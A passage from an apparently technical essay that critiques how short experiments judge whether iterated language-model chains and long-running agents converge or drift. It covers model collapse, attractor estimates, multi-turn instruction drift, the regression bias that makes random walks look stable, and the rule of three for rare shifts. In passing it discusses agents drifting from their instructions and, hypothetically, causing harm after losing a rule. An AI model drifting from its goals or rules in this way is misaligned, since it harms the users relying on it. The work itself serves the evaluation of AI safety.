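If each learner misses one setting at random and fills it in from the prior, the chain has forgotten its start only when every setting has been missed at least once. As the chain goes on, each step is more likely to hit a setting that was already missed, so covering all n settings takes roughly n ln n steps. That is about 60 steps for 20 settings and 6,900 for 1,000. If each learner misses 100 of the 1,000, fewer than 70 steps are enough. So if each step loses the same number of settings, a small test memory will settle within a short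 chain, long before a large memory does.

#### Memories that grow

Chazelle and Wang ask what happens if each learner receives more observations than the last. In the proportion example, the share of the original deviation that survives is the product of the carry-over coefficients. This share falls to zero if every learner receives the same number of observations. It also falls to zero if the number grows in proportion to the number of steps, but much more slowly. With a prior worth ten observations, if the first learner receives 100 observations and each later learner receives 100 more than the one before, 38% of the deviation remains after 10,000 steps. If every learner receives 100, about half is gone after seven steps.

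Slightly faster growth in sample size preserves part of the deviation forever. Chazelle and Wang prove that, for bell-shaped distributions, a sample that grows just faster than the number of steps preserves the original value with high probability. For a finite list of distinct hypotheses, growth in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps is enough, because each additional example cuts the risk of confusing two hypotheses by a constant factor. An agent that saves everything it does has a memory that grows in proportion to its number of steps, which for bell-shaped distributions is the boundary between forgetting its start and keeping it. An experiment with a fixed-size memory cannot show the effect of this growth.

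### Models that train on their own output

In another kind of chain, called self-training, each model learns from data that the previous model generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that this goes wrong. According to Perez and colleagues' summary of this research, such chains sometimes collapse towards the most likely outputs, and the rare ones disappear.

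The proportion formula shows how this can happen. A model that fits its training data exactly, with no prior of its own, has a + b = 0 and therefore φ = 1. Its estimates follow a random walk that stays at 0 or 1 once it gets there. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 sentences and each round generates 1,000 sentences. The chance that the phrase doesn't appear in a given round is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on those sentences, it never learns the phrase, and no later model can bring it back. The chain eventually settles because it has lost variety.

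Much depends on what happens to the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every round with adding each new batch to everything before it. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy points, makes the difference easy to calculate. Let E be the expected squared error from fitting one batch. If each model trains only on the previous model's batch, every round adds a new independent error, and after n rounds the total is

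n × E

If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the training set in round n. It moves the fitted line by 1/n of its own error, which adds E/n² to the squared error. The total is then

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) < E × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 E

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its original size with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

Accumulating data makes the training set larger every round, so training takes more compute. A developer could avoid this by training each model on a fixed-size random sample of everything collected so far. By the same reasoning, the error then stays below about 3.3 E, so sampling keeps most of the protection that accumulation provides.

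Consistent bias is a more serious problem for accumulation than random error. Suppose every generated batch is slightly more agreeable than the model that produced it, by an amount β. With replacement, the bias after n rounds is about nβ. With accumulation, round n adds β/n, and the total, β(1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n), has no upper limit. It reaches 1.9β after ten rounds, 4.2β after 100 and 8.8β after 10,000. The curve flattens so much that an experimenter would probably report that it had levelled off, yet the bias more than doubles between round 100 and round 10,000. The 1.64 limit covers only random errors, and changes in values often have a direction.

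Even where accumulation stops the error from growing, the chain has no attractor. The fitted line slows down because each new batch counts for less than the last, so different chains stop in different places, determined by chance. An attractor would bring the chains together, so levelling off alone does not show that a chain has one.

### Where language-model chains end up

Perez and colleagues looked for attractors in all 1,800 of their 50-step chains. For each combination of model and instruction, they drew a straight line through the 100 chains that best predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

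final score = I + s × initial score

If the same rule applied to each further 50 steps, the score would approach I/(1 − s) whenever s lies between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues take this value as the attractor's position and 1 − s as its strength. A strength of 1 means the initial score does not affect the final one. Every combination they tested had an attractor by this definition.

Freer instructions produced stronger attractors. The pull was strongest in chains that continued a text, weaker in chains that took inspiration from it, and weakest in chains that rephrased it. One starting text was a furious message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 steps with GPT-3.5, the text in the rephrasing chain still ended a friendship, but more politely. The text in the inspiration chain had become an appeal for authentic relationships, and the one in the continuation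 chain was a tribute to a dead friend. A further experiment with Llama 3 8B used instructions ranging from "very minor" to "radical" changes and found the same pattern for every measure except length. The bottleneck theory would predict this, since a looser instruction lets less of the old text constrain the new one, but Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do.

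To check their method, they estimated the attractors again from only the first ten steps and compared the results with the texts at step 50. The predictions looked right to them on the plots, although one predicted position was outside the plotted range. This is the most direct evidence that ten steps can predict fifty, but a comparison by eye is a weak test. A slope of 0.5 after 50 steps could come from a steady pull with a half-life of 50 steps, or from a single large change at the first rewrite, when a model replaces a human's wording with its own, and no pull afterwards. The slope at step ten would be 0.87 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so reporting the slopes at both steps would have distinguished them.

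Weak attractors are also hard to locate. If I is 1, raising s from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the predicted position from 10 to 20. On the difficulty scale, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, that is the difference between a text for a teenager and one for a postgraduate. A single line can also miss the pattern. With both Llama 3 models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values, but the formula gives only one position.

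Ten steps were too few to reveal a sudden increase in hashtags. In a chain where Mistral 7B kept continuing a text about making Chinese chess accessible, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 at step 14. By step 45, the text was almost entirely hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed hashtags like these before their main analysis and discussed the jump separately, so their attractor estimates exclude it.

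#### Scores that run out of room

Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four measures, with scores quickly gathering in a narrow peak near 0. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so a text with no rude language left can't score any lower. This floor explains why the scores stopped falling, but it doesn't explain why they didn't rise again, so the fact that they stayed low suggests a real pull toward 0. The flat curve doesn't show whether the texts themselves had settled, because a text can keep changing while its score stays the same.

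A limited scale can even make it look as if there is an attractor when there is none. For example, a score between 0 and 100 might follow a random walk with a typical step of 5 points and turn back at either end. Chains that start near an end can then mostly move towards the middle. If the starting scores are evenly spread, a line fitted to the scores after 50 steps against the starting scores has a slope of about 0.5. By the formula of Perez and colleagues, that is an attractor at 50 with a strength of about 0.5, although nothing pulls the score towards 50. This effect can't account for toxicity, which gathered at the end of the scale, but it could matter for any score that ends up in the middle.

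#### Paraphrases that alternate

Some chains settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Each new version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier more than the one just before it. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a "safeguard", then as a "protection", then as a "safeguard" again, and the rest of the sentence alternated too.

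Wang and colleagues measured two-step cycles by averaging the edit distance between versions two steps apart and subtracting it from 1, so that a perfect cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. A high score alone doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that never changed would also score 1. Comparing all 15 versions with each other gives better evidence, because the odd and even steps form two distinct groups. The alternation continued when the researchers switched between four models or four instructions.

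A carry-over coefficient close to −1 reverses a deviation at each step but leaves it almost the same size. The result of an experiment then depends heavily on when the text is measured. An experimenter who compares each version with the previous one will keep finding changes, even though the text looks almost unchanged if only the even steps are checked.

The chains may have settled partly because of how the experiment selected each output. At each step, the model produced ten candidates and the experiment passed on the most probable one, much like Griffiths and Kalish's learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis. An agent that uses its first draft might settle less firmly. The filibuster sentence stayed about the filibuster, and each text settled into its own small cycle, so knowing where one chain ended wouldn't help much in predicting where another would end.

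#### Models in conversation

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and removed the part due to the topic. Conversations started in a shared region, but those of different models then moved toward different end regions. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected settings three times, the conversations reached similar places each time.

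They also report that a separation score is above 1 for every model, which they take as a sign that the end regions are distinct. The score divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the model's own spread. But that average distance already includes the spread of both groups. If W_A and W_B are the two spreads and D is the distance between the centres, the score equals

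1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

which is at least 1 even if the regions overlap completely. Two identical regions would score 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.08, is clearly separate or has a far more compact region than its neighbour. Four of the eight models score below 2, which means that the nearest model's centre lies within their own typical spread. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence for attractors than the score is. Their end regions are also simply where the conversations were at the last turn, and a conversation that was still moving at turn 20 would have one too.

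Where a model settles also depends on its partner. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two ended on average 24% closer together than they did when each talked to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. A resting point measured with a model talking to itself may therefore be a poor predictor of where an agent settles when it works with other agents.

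Longer conversations give some evidence that models stay where they settle. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models, with two copies of the model talking freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven, sorted all the conversations into six ordered phases, the last being a "spiritual bliss" state of meditative and increasingly symbolic language. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached this state in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly remained in earlier phases. Once a model reached the last phase, the scale could show a return to an earlier one but not further change in the same direction. All conversations opened with "Hello!", so they offer less evidence of convergence from different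 starts than Ko and Geiping's 20 topics do.

The models' stated values also changed. After the conversations, the models rated the world as safer and better than they had before, and were more likely to endorse moral relativism. The instruction that set up the conversation accounted for some of this, but the conversation changed more positions.

In conversations like these, the model reads a growing transcript, so the sixtieth message is added to 59 earlier ones and changes only a small part of what the model reads. That alone would slow the drift somewhat, as it does when training data accumulate. An agent that compacts its transcript loses this effect, because a summary replaces most of the earlier messages and the next message again makes up a large share of the text. None of these experiments tested whether a settled conversation stays settled after compaction.

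## Why a slow random walk looks like convergence in a short chain

Suppose two agents start with the same score. One agent's score follows a random walk. The other's has a carry-over coefficient φ of 0.999, which means a pull of 0.001 per step and a half-life of about 690 steps. Both start exactly at the second agent's resting point, and both receive a new random error with variance σ² at every step. Across many such chains, the variance after t steps is

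tσ² for the random walk

σ² (1 − φ²ᵗ) / (1 − φ²) for the chain with a pull

The table gives variances in multiples of σ² and distances in multiples of σ.

| Steps | Variance, random walk | Variance, φ = 0.999 | Typical distance, random walk | Typical distance, φ = 0.999 | Chains needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 19.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 22,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 165 | 14 | 13 | 220 |
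| 1,000 | 1,000 | 433 | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 22 | A few |

If each step adds a half-point error, as in the earlier example, the random walk typically moves 50 points in 10,000 steps, while the agent with the pull moves only 11.

The last column follows from a standard result. A variance estimated from M chains has a relative standard error of √(2/M). At 20 steps the two variances differ by 1.9%, and for that difference to be twice the standard error,

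M = 8 / 0.019² ≈ 22,000

Even with that many chains, an experimenter would miss the difference about half the time, and would need about 44,000 chains for an 80% chance of finding it. The calculation assumes that the experimenter knows σ² exactly, and an error of 2% in σ² would hide the whole difference. With the 100 chains that Perez and colleagues ran for each model and instruction, the standard error would be 14%, seven times the difference.

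Using longer chains is much more efficient than using more chains. Making each chain ten times as long cuts the number needed by a factor of 100, so the experiment needs a tenth as many steps in total.

### A restoring force in eight turns

Researchers don't run 22,000 chains, so they usually look for the pull within each chain by checking whether high values tend to be followed by falls. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations of eight to ten turns, to find out whether a model keeps straying further from its instructions as a conversation gets longer or whether the straying levels off.

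The experiment measured drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. It is zero when the models agree completely and grows as they differ more. The reference model was GPT-4.1, which received the user's original goal along with the whole conversation.

In their writing task, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user asked for changes that conflicted with those rules, first a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote. The researchers also used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and had the tested models play the customers. In both settings, the divergence fluctuated from turn to turn but did not keep climbing.

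To explain this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence D at each turn:

D₍ₜ₊₁₎ − Dₜ = a + b Dₜ + noise

If the divergence converges, the slope b equals φ − 1 and the resting point is −a/b. A random walk has a true slope of 0. Dongre and colleagues take a negative slope as evidence of a restoring force, and all six slopes they published are negative. The carry-over column below, which is not from their paper, adds 1 to each slope.

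| Model | Reminders of the goal | Slope b | Estimated resting point | Share of variance explained (R²) | Implied carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 | 0.72 | −0.43 |
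| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 | 0.54 | −1.44 |

Each line appears to be based on seven points, one for each change between consecutive turns in an eight-turn chain. All six rank correlations in the published table are possible with seven points, while none is possible with eight and only one is possible with nine.

### Why random walks have negative slopes

A negative slope is weak evidence of a pull, because short random walks produce negative slopes too. For example, a walk that moves up one for heads and down one for tails can give a negative slope when we fit the same line to the changes from three coin tosses.

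| Tosses | Level before each toss | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, heads | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0, 1, 2 | −1 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0, 1, 0 | −2 |
| Heads, tails, tails | 0, 1, 0 | −1 |

The four sequences that start with tails are mirror images and have the same slopes. The average slope over all eight is −1, and none is positive, even though the flips are independent. This happens because the highest level in a walk must be followed by a fall unless it comes last, since a rise would have made a new highest level. Likewise, the lowest level must be followed by a rise unless it comes last. These turning points tilt the fitted line downward, which looks like a pull towards the middle.

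The effect shrinks as the chain gets longer. In 1954, the statistician Maurice Kendall published an approximation for chains that do have a resting point, in which the estimated carry-over coefficient is too low by an average of

(1 + 3φ) / T

where T is the number of steps. As φ approaches 1, this becomes 4/T, or about 0.57 for seven changes. The formula is rough for so few points, but it suggests that the slope for a pure random walk would average somewhere around −0.6 in a study of this length. Averaging many conversations into one curve before fitting the line wouldn't help. The average of many random walks is another random walk with smaller steps, and the size of the steps doesn't affect the slope.

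The bias is smaller if the experimenter knows the resting point instead of estimating it. *On the Bias of the Least Squares Estimator* (Le Breton and Pham, 1989) gives this smaller bias as about 1.78/T for a true random walk when T, the number of steps, is large. At 20 steps that is roughly 0.09, or 90 times the pull of 0.001 in the opening example.

More sophisticated methods don't solve the problem. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, compared six ways of estimating the carry-over coefficient. With ten time points, every method underestimated positive coefficients. They also cite an earlier simulation with only six points, in which the average estimate of a true coefficient of 0.90 was 0.17. An experimenter would conclude from that estimate that the process keeps less than a fifth of any deviation from its mean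 at each step, when it actually keeps nine tenths.

Krone and colleagues also checked how often each method detected any carry-over. With ten points, no method had an 80% chance of detecting a positive coefficient, even one of 0.9. They advise at least 50 time points for studying how such estimates change over time.

Because of this bias, a test for a random walk needs a stricter threshold than an ordinary regression. With seven points, an ordinary one-sided test would reject a random walk if the slope were about two standard errors below zero. The threshold that David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out in the 1970s is about three standard errors for 25 observations and higher for fewer. The R² values in Dongre and colleagues' table imply slopes between 1.4 and 3.6 standard errors below zero, and only the slope for Llama 3.1 8B without reminders is more than three below.

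### When noise outweighs drift

Bias alone doesn't explain why so many of the slopes are close to −1, but noise in the score can. Suppose the true level xₜ follows a random walk, and the experimenter sees

yₜ = xₜ + mₜ

where mₜ is independent noise with variance τ². If a score is too high by chance at one turn, the next one will probably be lower, even if the agent hasn't changed. Let V be the variance of the true level over the course of the chain. Apart from the small-sample bias, the fitted slope is then about

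−τ² / (V + τ²)

When the noise is much larger than the drift, this is close to −1, whether the true level follows a random walk, converges slowly or stays constant.

Pure noise around a fixed level gives a slope slightly below −1 in a short series. Poterba and Summers (1988) explain why in a footnote to *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*. In a sample of T independent values, the expected correlation between neighbours is −1/(T − 1) rather than zero. For eight turns that is −1/7, so the expected slope is about −1.14, close to the median of the six published slopes, −1.15.

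A series with no dynamics would also give R² values close to the published ones, which Dongre and colleagues read as a sign that the model captures much of the variation. Each change in a noisy score contains two independent pieces of noise, one from the current turn and one from the next, and the current score can predict only the first. Pure noise should therefore give an R² of about 0.5. The published values have a median of 0.52, and two of them are 0.494.

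The GPT-4.1 rows are the closest thing to a control in the study because they compare the reference model with itself. Dongre and colleagues describe this self-divergence as negligible, below 0.05. Yet the regression for GPT-4.1 has a slope of −0.957, similar to the slopes for the Llama models, and a typical residual of 2.7. Whatever causes that variation, the method produces an apparently strong restoring force in a series that should have almost no divergence.

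None of this shows that the divergence was really following a random walk. It may well have been stable. But noise of this size could easily hide a slow walk. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 4.3. Suppose the true divergence also followed a random walk with a typical step of 0.3. The average squared difference between two scores taken k turns apart would be

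2τ² + kσ²

which is 36.3 + 0.6 after seven turns, so the walk would add less than 2%. After 10,000 turns it would add 900, and the true divergence would typically have moved by 30, twice the estimated resting point of 14.8. The seven-turn regression would give nearly the same slope with or without the walk.

Collecting more turns doesn't automatically correct for noise. In a second simulation, Krone and colleagues generated series whose errors partly persisted into the next time point, then fitted a model that ignored this persistence. A converging process measured with noise produces series of this kind. The larger the ignored persistence was, the further off the estimated carry-over was. With maximum likelihood, a standard estimation method, the bias was in most cases larger with 50 time points than with 25.

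#### A slope that implies instability

The slope of −2.444 for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders raises a different problem. Taken literally, it describes divergence, with growing swings around the resting point. It means a carry-over coefficient of −1.444, so each turn reverses a deviation and makes it 44% larger. A deviation of 1 would become −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0, and would be about 13 in size after seven turns. Dongre and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which comes from simple arithmetic on the published table.

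Stability therefore requires a slope between −2 and 0. The bound that Dongre and colleagues derive for their model is narrower because it uses a contraction factor between 0 and 1, and only the first of the six regressions gives a carry-over coefficient in that range. The most likely explanation is a poor estimate from seven noisy points, two of them just after reminders. But if noise and reminders can push one slope to −2.4, they can push others to −1.

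#### What the study does support

Dongre and colleagues call their bound "interpretive", say that their model is not a full description of all language models, and list the small number of models and tasks as a limitation. They also bootstrapped the slopes by repeatedly drawing a random selection of whole conversations and refitting the line. The 95% intervals were entirely negative, so a few odd conversations are probably not responsible for the negative sign. But bootstrapping can't remove the bias or the noise, because every conversation it draws is as short and noisy as the originals.

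The result on reminders is stronger because it doesn't depend on the slope. When the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the τ-bench conversations, average divergence fell by 7.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.5% for Qwen 2 7B and 11.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. Another model rated, from one to five, how well the responses fitted the customer's goal and profile, and Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 2.7 to 3.4. A developer can use the result on reminders without knowing whether the divergence would eventually have settled.

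The flat curves are evidence against explosive growth within eight turns, but much weaker evidence against steady growth. With noise of 4.3 per turn, a trend estimated from eight turns has a standard error of about 0.66 per turn. A rise of one unit per turn could easily go unnoticed, and it would double Llama 3.1 70B's divergence within 15 turns.

*AMEL* (2026), which tests whether earlier verdicts in a conversation sway a model's next one, treats the equilibrium as established. It cites Dongre and colleagues as having shown that drift stabilises, and says its own results fit that account because the effect stayed flat between 5 and 50 earlier turns. This is useful evidence that this particular bias doesn't keep growing over 50 turns. But the experimenter fixed the share of "yes" and "no" verdicts in each history in advance, for example at 90% and 10%. The model's errors therefore couldn't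 build on one another as they would in a chain, so we can't tell from the flat curve whether anything would pull them back.

A theorem in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows how much can depend on the pull. The paper models an agent's drift D as

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where α is the rate at which drift builds up, γ the strength of recovery and dW random noise. This is the continuous-time version of saturating convergence, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The drift settles around an average of α/γ with variance σ²/(2γ), so if γ is larger than α, expected drift stays below 1 indefinitely. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that γ is above zero, which is exactly what a short chain has trouble establishing. If the true γ is 0.001 and a developer estimates 0.5 from a short, noisy series, the predicted variance is 500 times too small and the typical deviation 22 times too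 small. If γ is zero, there is no limit at all.

### Longer chains or closer measurement

An experimenter with a 20-step chain might hope to learn more from it by measuring more often, such as by scoring the text after every changed sentence instead of every full rewrite. Economists studied this approach in the 1980s while testing whether share prices follow a random walk. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller (1984) calculated the power of several tests, meaning their chance of detecting a pull when there is one. They held the span of the data fixed and varied how often they observed the series. For a wide range of pulls, the power of their two regression-type tests depended more on the span than on the number of observations. The power of a third test, based on runs of movement in the same direction, fell rapidly once observations became too frequent.

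A short calculation shows why. Let κ be the strength of the pull per step, T the span in steps, and h the interval between measurements. There are T/h measurements, and the carry-over from one to the next is e^(−κh). When h is small, the standard error of that carry-over is about

√((1 − e^(−2κh)) / (T/h)) ≈ h √(2κ/T)

To get the pull per step, the experimenter divides by h, which gives a standard error of

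√(2κ/T)

The result does not depend on the interval h. Measuring twice as often doubles the number of data points, but the change between neighbouring points is so much smaller that the extra points add almost no information about the pull. For the estimate to be twice its standard error, T must be 8/κ. With a pull of 0.001 per step, a single chain that has already settled needs 8,000 steps.

In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' chains of invented languages, scoring the language after every interaction would give 120 times as many data points as scoring it once per generation, but hardly any more information about a slow pull that takes hundreds of generations. Frequent scoring can still average out noise in the scores, and it shows more precisely when a change happened.

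The bias also depends on the time span the data cover. *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter* (Yu, 2012) simulates 756 daily observations over three years. By Yu's corrected formula, a true mean-reversion rate of 0.5 per year would be estimated at about 0.96 on average, so the process would seem to recover nearly twice as fast as it does. Hourly observations over the same three years would barely change that error.

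Yu also found that the bias disappears as the pull approaches zero if the resting point is known and the series starts at a distance from it that is typical for the process. When the pull is very weak, that distance is very large, so starting chains far from their resting point can help.

Short series can also hide a real pull toward an average. Poterba and Summers simulated share prices as the sum of two parts, one following a random walk and the other returning to its average with a half-life of 2.9 years. Each series had 720 monthly returns, covering 60 years, or about 21 half-lives. They set each test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Even the best test missed the pull in 76% of cases when the returning part caused three quarters of the variation in returns, and in 92% when it caused one quarter.

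An agent's score could easily be a mixture like this. For example, the agent's tone might return to the model's usual style after each session while its notes about a customer wander. The score would have a pull and still drift without limit. For such a mixture, 21 half-lives are too few to reliably detect the pull, and a laboratory chain may not last even one half-life.

### The same dispute in evolutionary biology

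Biologists have had a similar argument about how traits such as body size evolve. They use an evolutionary tree of living species to test whether a trait wandered at random or was drawn towards an optimum, and they model the second case as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015) tested how often this method finds a pull that isn't there. They simulated a random walk on each of 56,000 artificial trees, fitted both models and chose between them with a standard test that should be wrong 5% of the time.

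With 25 species, the test wrongly favoured the pull in 9.5% of the simplest trees and in 19.1% of trees in which new species appeared at a rapidly increasing rate. The error rate fell as the trees grew, but the median published study that used the model had only 58 species.

Measurement error made a much larger difference. The table shows how often the test favoured a pull when the true trait followed a random walk and the researchers added errors of different sizes.

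| Species | No error | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 25.1% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 48.7% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

More data reduces false alarms when there is no measurement error, but otherwise it makes researchers increasingly certain of a pull that doesn't exist. Cooper and colleagues point out that the test is right to reject a pure random walk, because the data also contain noise. The mistake is to interpret the better fit of a model with a pull as a fact about evolution. A laboratory that runs hundreds of chains with an unreliable judge could make the same mistake about an agent.

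Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note"* that these warnings are misleading. Biologists mostly use the model to compare optima, such as those of grazing and browsing animals, but Cooper and colleagues tested only models with a single optimum. Grabowski and colleagues also object to relying on a significance test alone. They repeated the random-walk simulations, with 50 runs per setting, and looked at the estimated half-life and its uncertainty.

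In the worst setting, the test wrongly favoured a pull in eight of the 50 runs (16%). But in seven of those eight, the plausible range for the half-life extended beyond the age of the whole tree, so a researcher who looked at that range would have seen that the data were also compatible with something close to a random walk. Only the remaining run would have misled them. Clear errors like this occurred in at most 4% of runs in any setting, and in none with 200 or more species.

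Biologists can estimate measurement error and include it in the model, which in simulations reduced the risk of mistaking the error for a pull. An AI researcher can do the same by scoring each saved state twice. The average squared difference between two scores of the same state is 2τ², where τ² is the noise variance. The researcher can then subtract the noise's contribution from the squared differences between states.

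Grabowski and colleagues go further and call the choice between the two models "largely fictitious", because a random walk is the limit of a very long half-life. That is reasonable for a biologist, who wants to describe what happened over the age of the tree. If a trait's half-life is three times that age, the trait has behaved almost like a random walk, and it matters little what the biologist calls it.

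A developer might test an agent for 20 steps and plan to run it for 10,000. Over the test, a half-life of 690 steps produces practically the same drift as an infinite one, and a well-calibrated interval for the half-life from a 20-step chain would usually include both. Over the deployment, the typical drift is more than four times as large if the half-life is infinite.

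## Why rare abrupt shifts escape short chains

A random walk and a slow pull both move an agent's score a little at every step, so enough data will separate them. An abrupt shift with a low hazard doesn't appear in most short records. If the hazard is one in 1,000 per step, an experimenter who runs 1,000 steps will see no shift 37% of the time, and those records look exactly like those of an agent that never shifts.

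### What a clean record rules out

With a constant hazard h, a record of n steps stays clean with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. An experimenter with a clean record can reject any hazard that would make it less than 5% likely, so the upper limit is the h that satisfies

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, which gives

h ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The paper traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

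Fifty clean chains of 20 steps make 1,000 clean steps, so the limit is 0.003. At that hazard, an agent would go through

0.003 × 10,000 = 30

shifts in 10,000 updates, provided that each shift leaves the hazard unchanged. The true number could also be zero. Now take a developer who wants the chance of any shift in 10,000 updates to be under 1%. The hazard must then be below about one in a million, and 3/n falls that low only when n reaches 3 million. In chains of 20 steps, that is 150,000 chains without a single shift.

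| Clean steps | Upper limit on the hazard | Expected shifts in 10,000 updates at that limit | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 30 | Practically certain |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 3 | 95% |
| 90,000 | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 28% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1% |

Even if a test as long as the deployment finds no shifts, it can't rule out three during the deployment. The third row uses the same number of rewrites as Perez and colleagues' telephone game, but there was a sudden burst of hashtags in that experiment, so it wasn't free of shifts.

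*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which the experimenters made a tool fail at random at preset rates, so they knew the hazard was above zero. At the three lowest rates, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, each of 90 test conditions had at most 50 trials, and the tool never failed. Someone who saw only the results might have concluded that the tool was reliable. The paper calls this the empty-tail artifact, and recommends counting the actual failures at the lowest rates before interpreting the curve.

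The limit also depends on how well the experimenter recognises shifts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a test catches only half of all shifts, 1,000 clean steps count as 500 and the limit doubles to 0.006.

How far should a clean record change an experimenter's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the probability of the record under two possible rates. The same method applies to a chain. Take hazards of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The ratio of the probabilities of 1,000 clean steps is

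(0.9999 / 0.99999)^1,000 ≈ 0.91

An experimenter who thought the two hazards equally likely before the test should afterwards lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 48%. Over 10,000 updates, the chance of a shift is 63% under the higher hazard and about 10% under the lower one. The test therefore provides little evidence about which hazard is correct, even though the difference matters a great deal.

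Short experiments are much better at detecting frequent shifts. If the chance of a shift were one in 100 at each step, only about one 1,000-step record in 23,000 would contain no shift. Kaur makes a similar point in defence of safety benchmarks, which provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones. These calculations assume that trials are roughly independent, but fifty chains that start from the same empty memory and work through the same tasks may all miss the same shift for the same reason.

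### When the risk grows with age

The rule of three treats the first step of a chain and the ten-thousandth as equally risky. Under that assumption, it makes no difference whether 1,000 clean steps come from one chain or from 200. But the hazard may depend on how full or how old the memory is. The probability of reaching step t without a shift is then

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × ... × (1 − hₜ)

and each step of a chain tests only its own hazard. Two hundred clean chains of five steps limit each of the first five hazards to about 0.015, because each had 200 chances to produce a shift. They contain no information about step 60, where the hazard could be 100%.

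Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) recorded a failure of this kind in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*. One of their agents, based on GPT-5.4-mini, worked through 5,000 crafting tasks and put its entire memory into every test prompt. It solved 4% to 8% of the test tasks up to task 2,000, and none from task 2,250 onwards. Between those checkpoints, the memory grew from 258,952 to 291,064 tokens, exceeding the model's limit of 272,000, so the system rejected the prompts.

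The memory grew by about 129 tokens per task. After 200 tasks it would have held about 26,000 tokens, a tenth of the limit, so a laboratory could have run a thousand chains of that length without seeing the failure. The constant-hazard formula is useless here, but anyone who knew that the failure would come when the memory filled up could have divided the 272,000-token limit by 129 and predicted it at around task 2,100.

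#### Shifts that need two events

The hazard can also rise with age when a shift requires two events and the first one leaves a lasting mark. Suppose an agent causes harm only if it has lost a rule and then receives a request that the rule forbade. Each event has a chance of one in 1,000 per step. If the agent recovers the rule unless the request comes at the very next step, the chance of harm in 10,000 steps is about

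10,000 × 0.001² = 1%

If the rule stays lost, the chance is 99.95%. The hazard at step t is then approximately

hₜ ≈ p × pt / (1 + pt)

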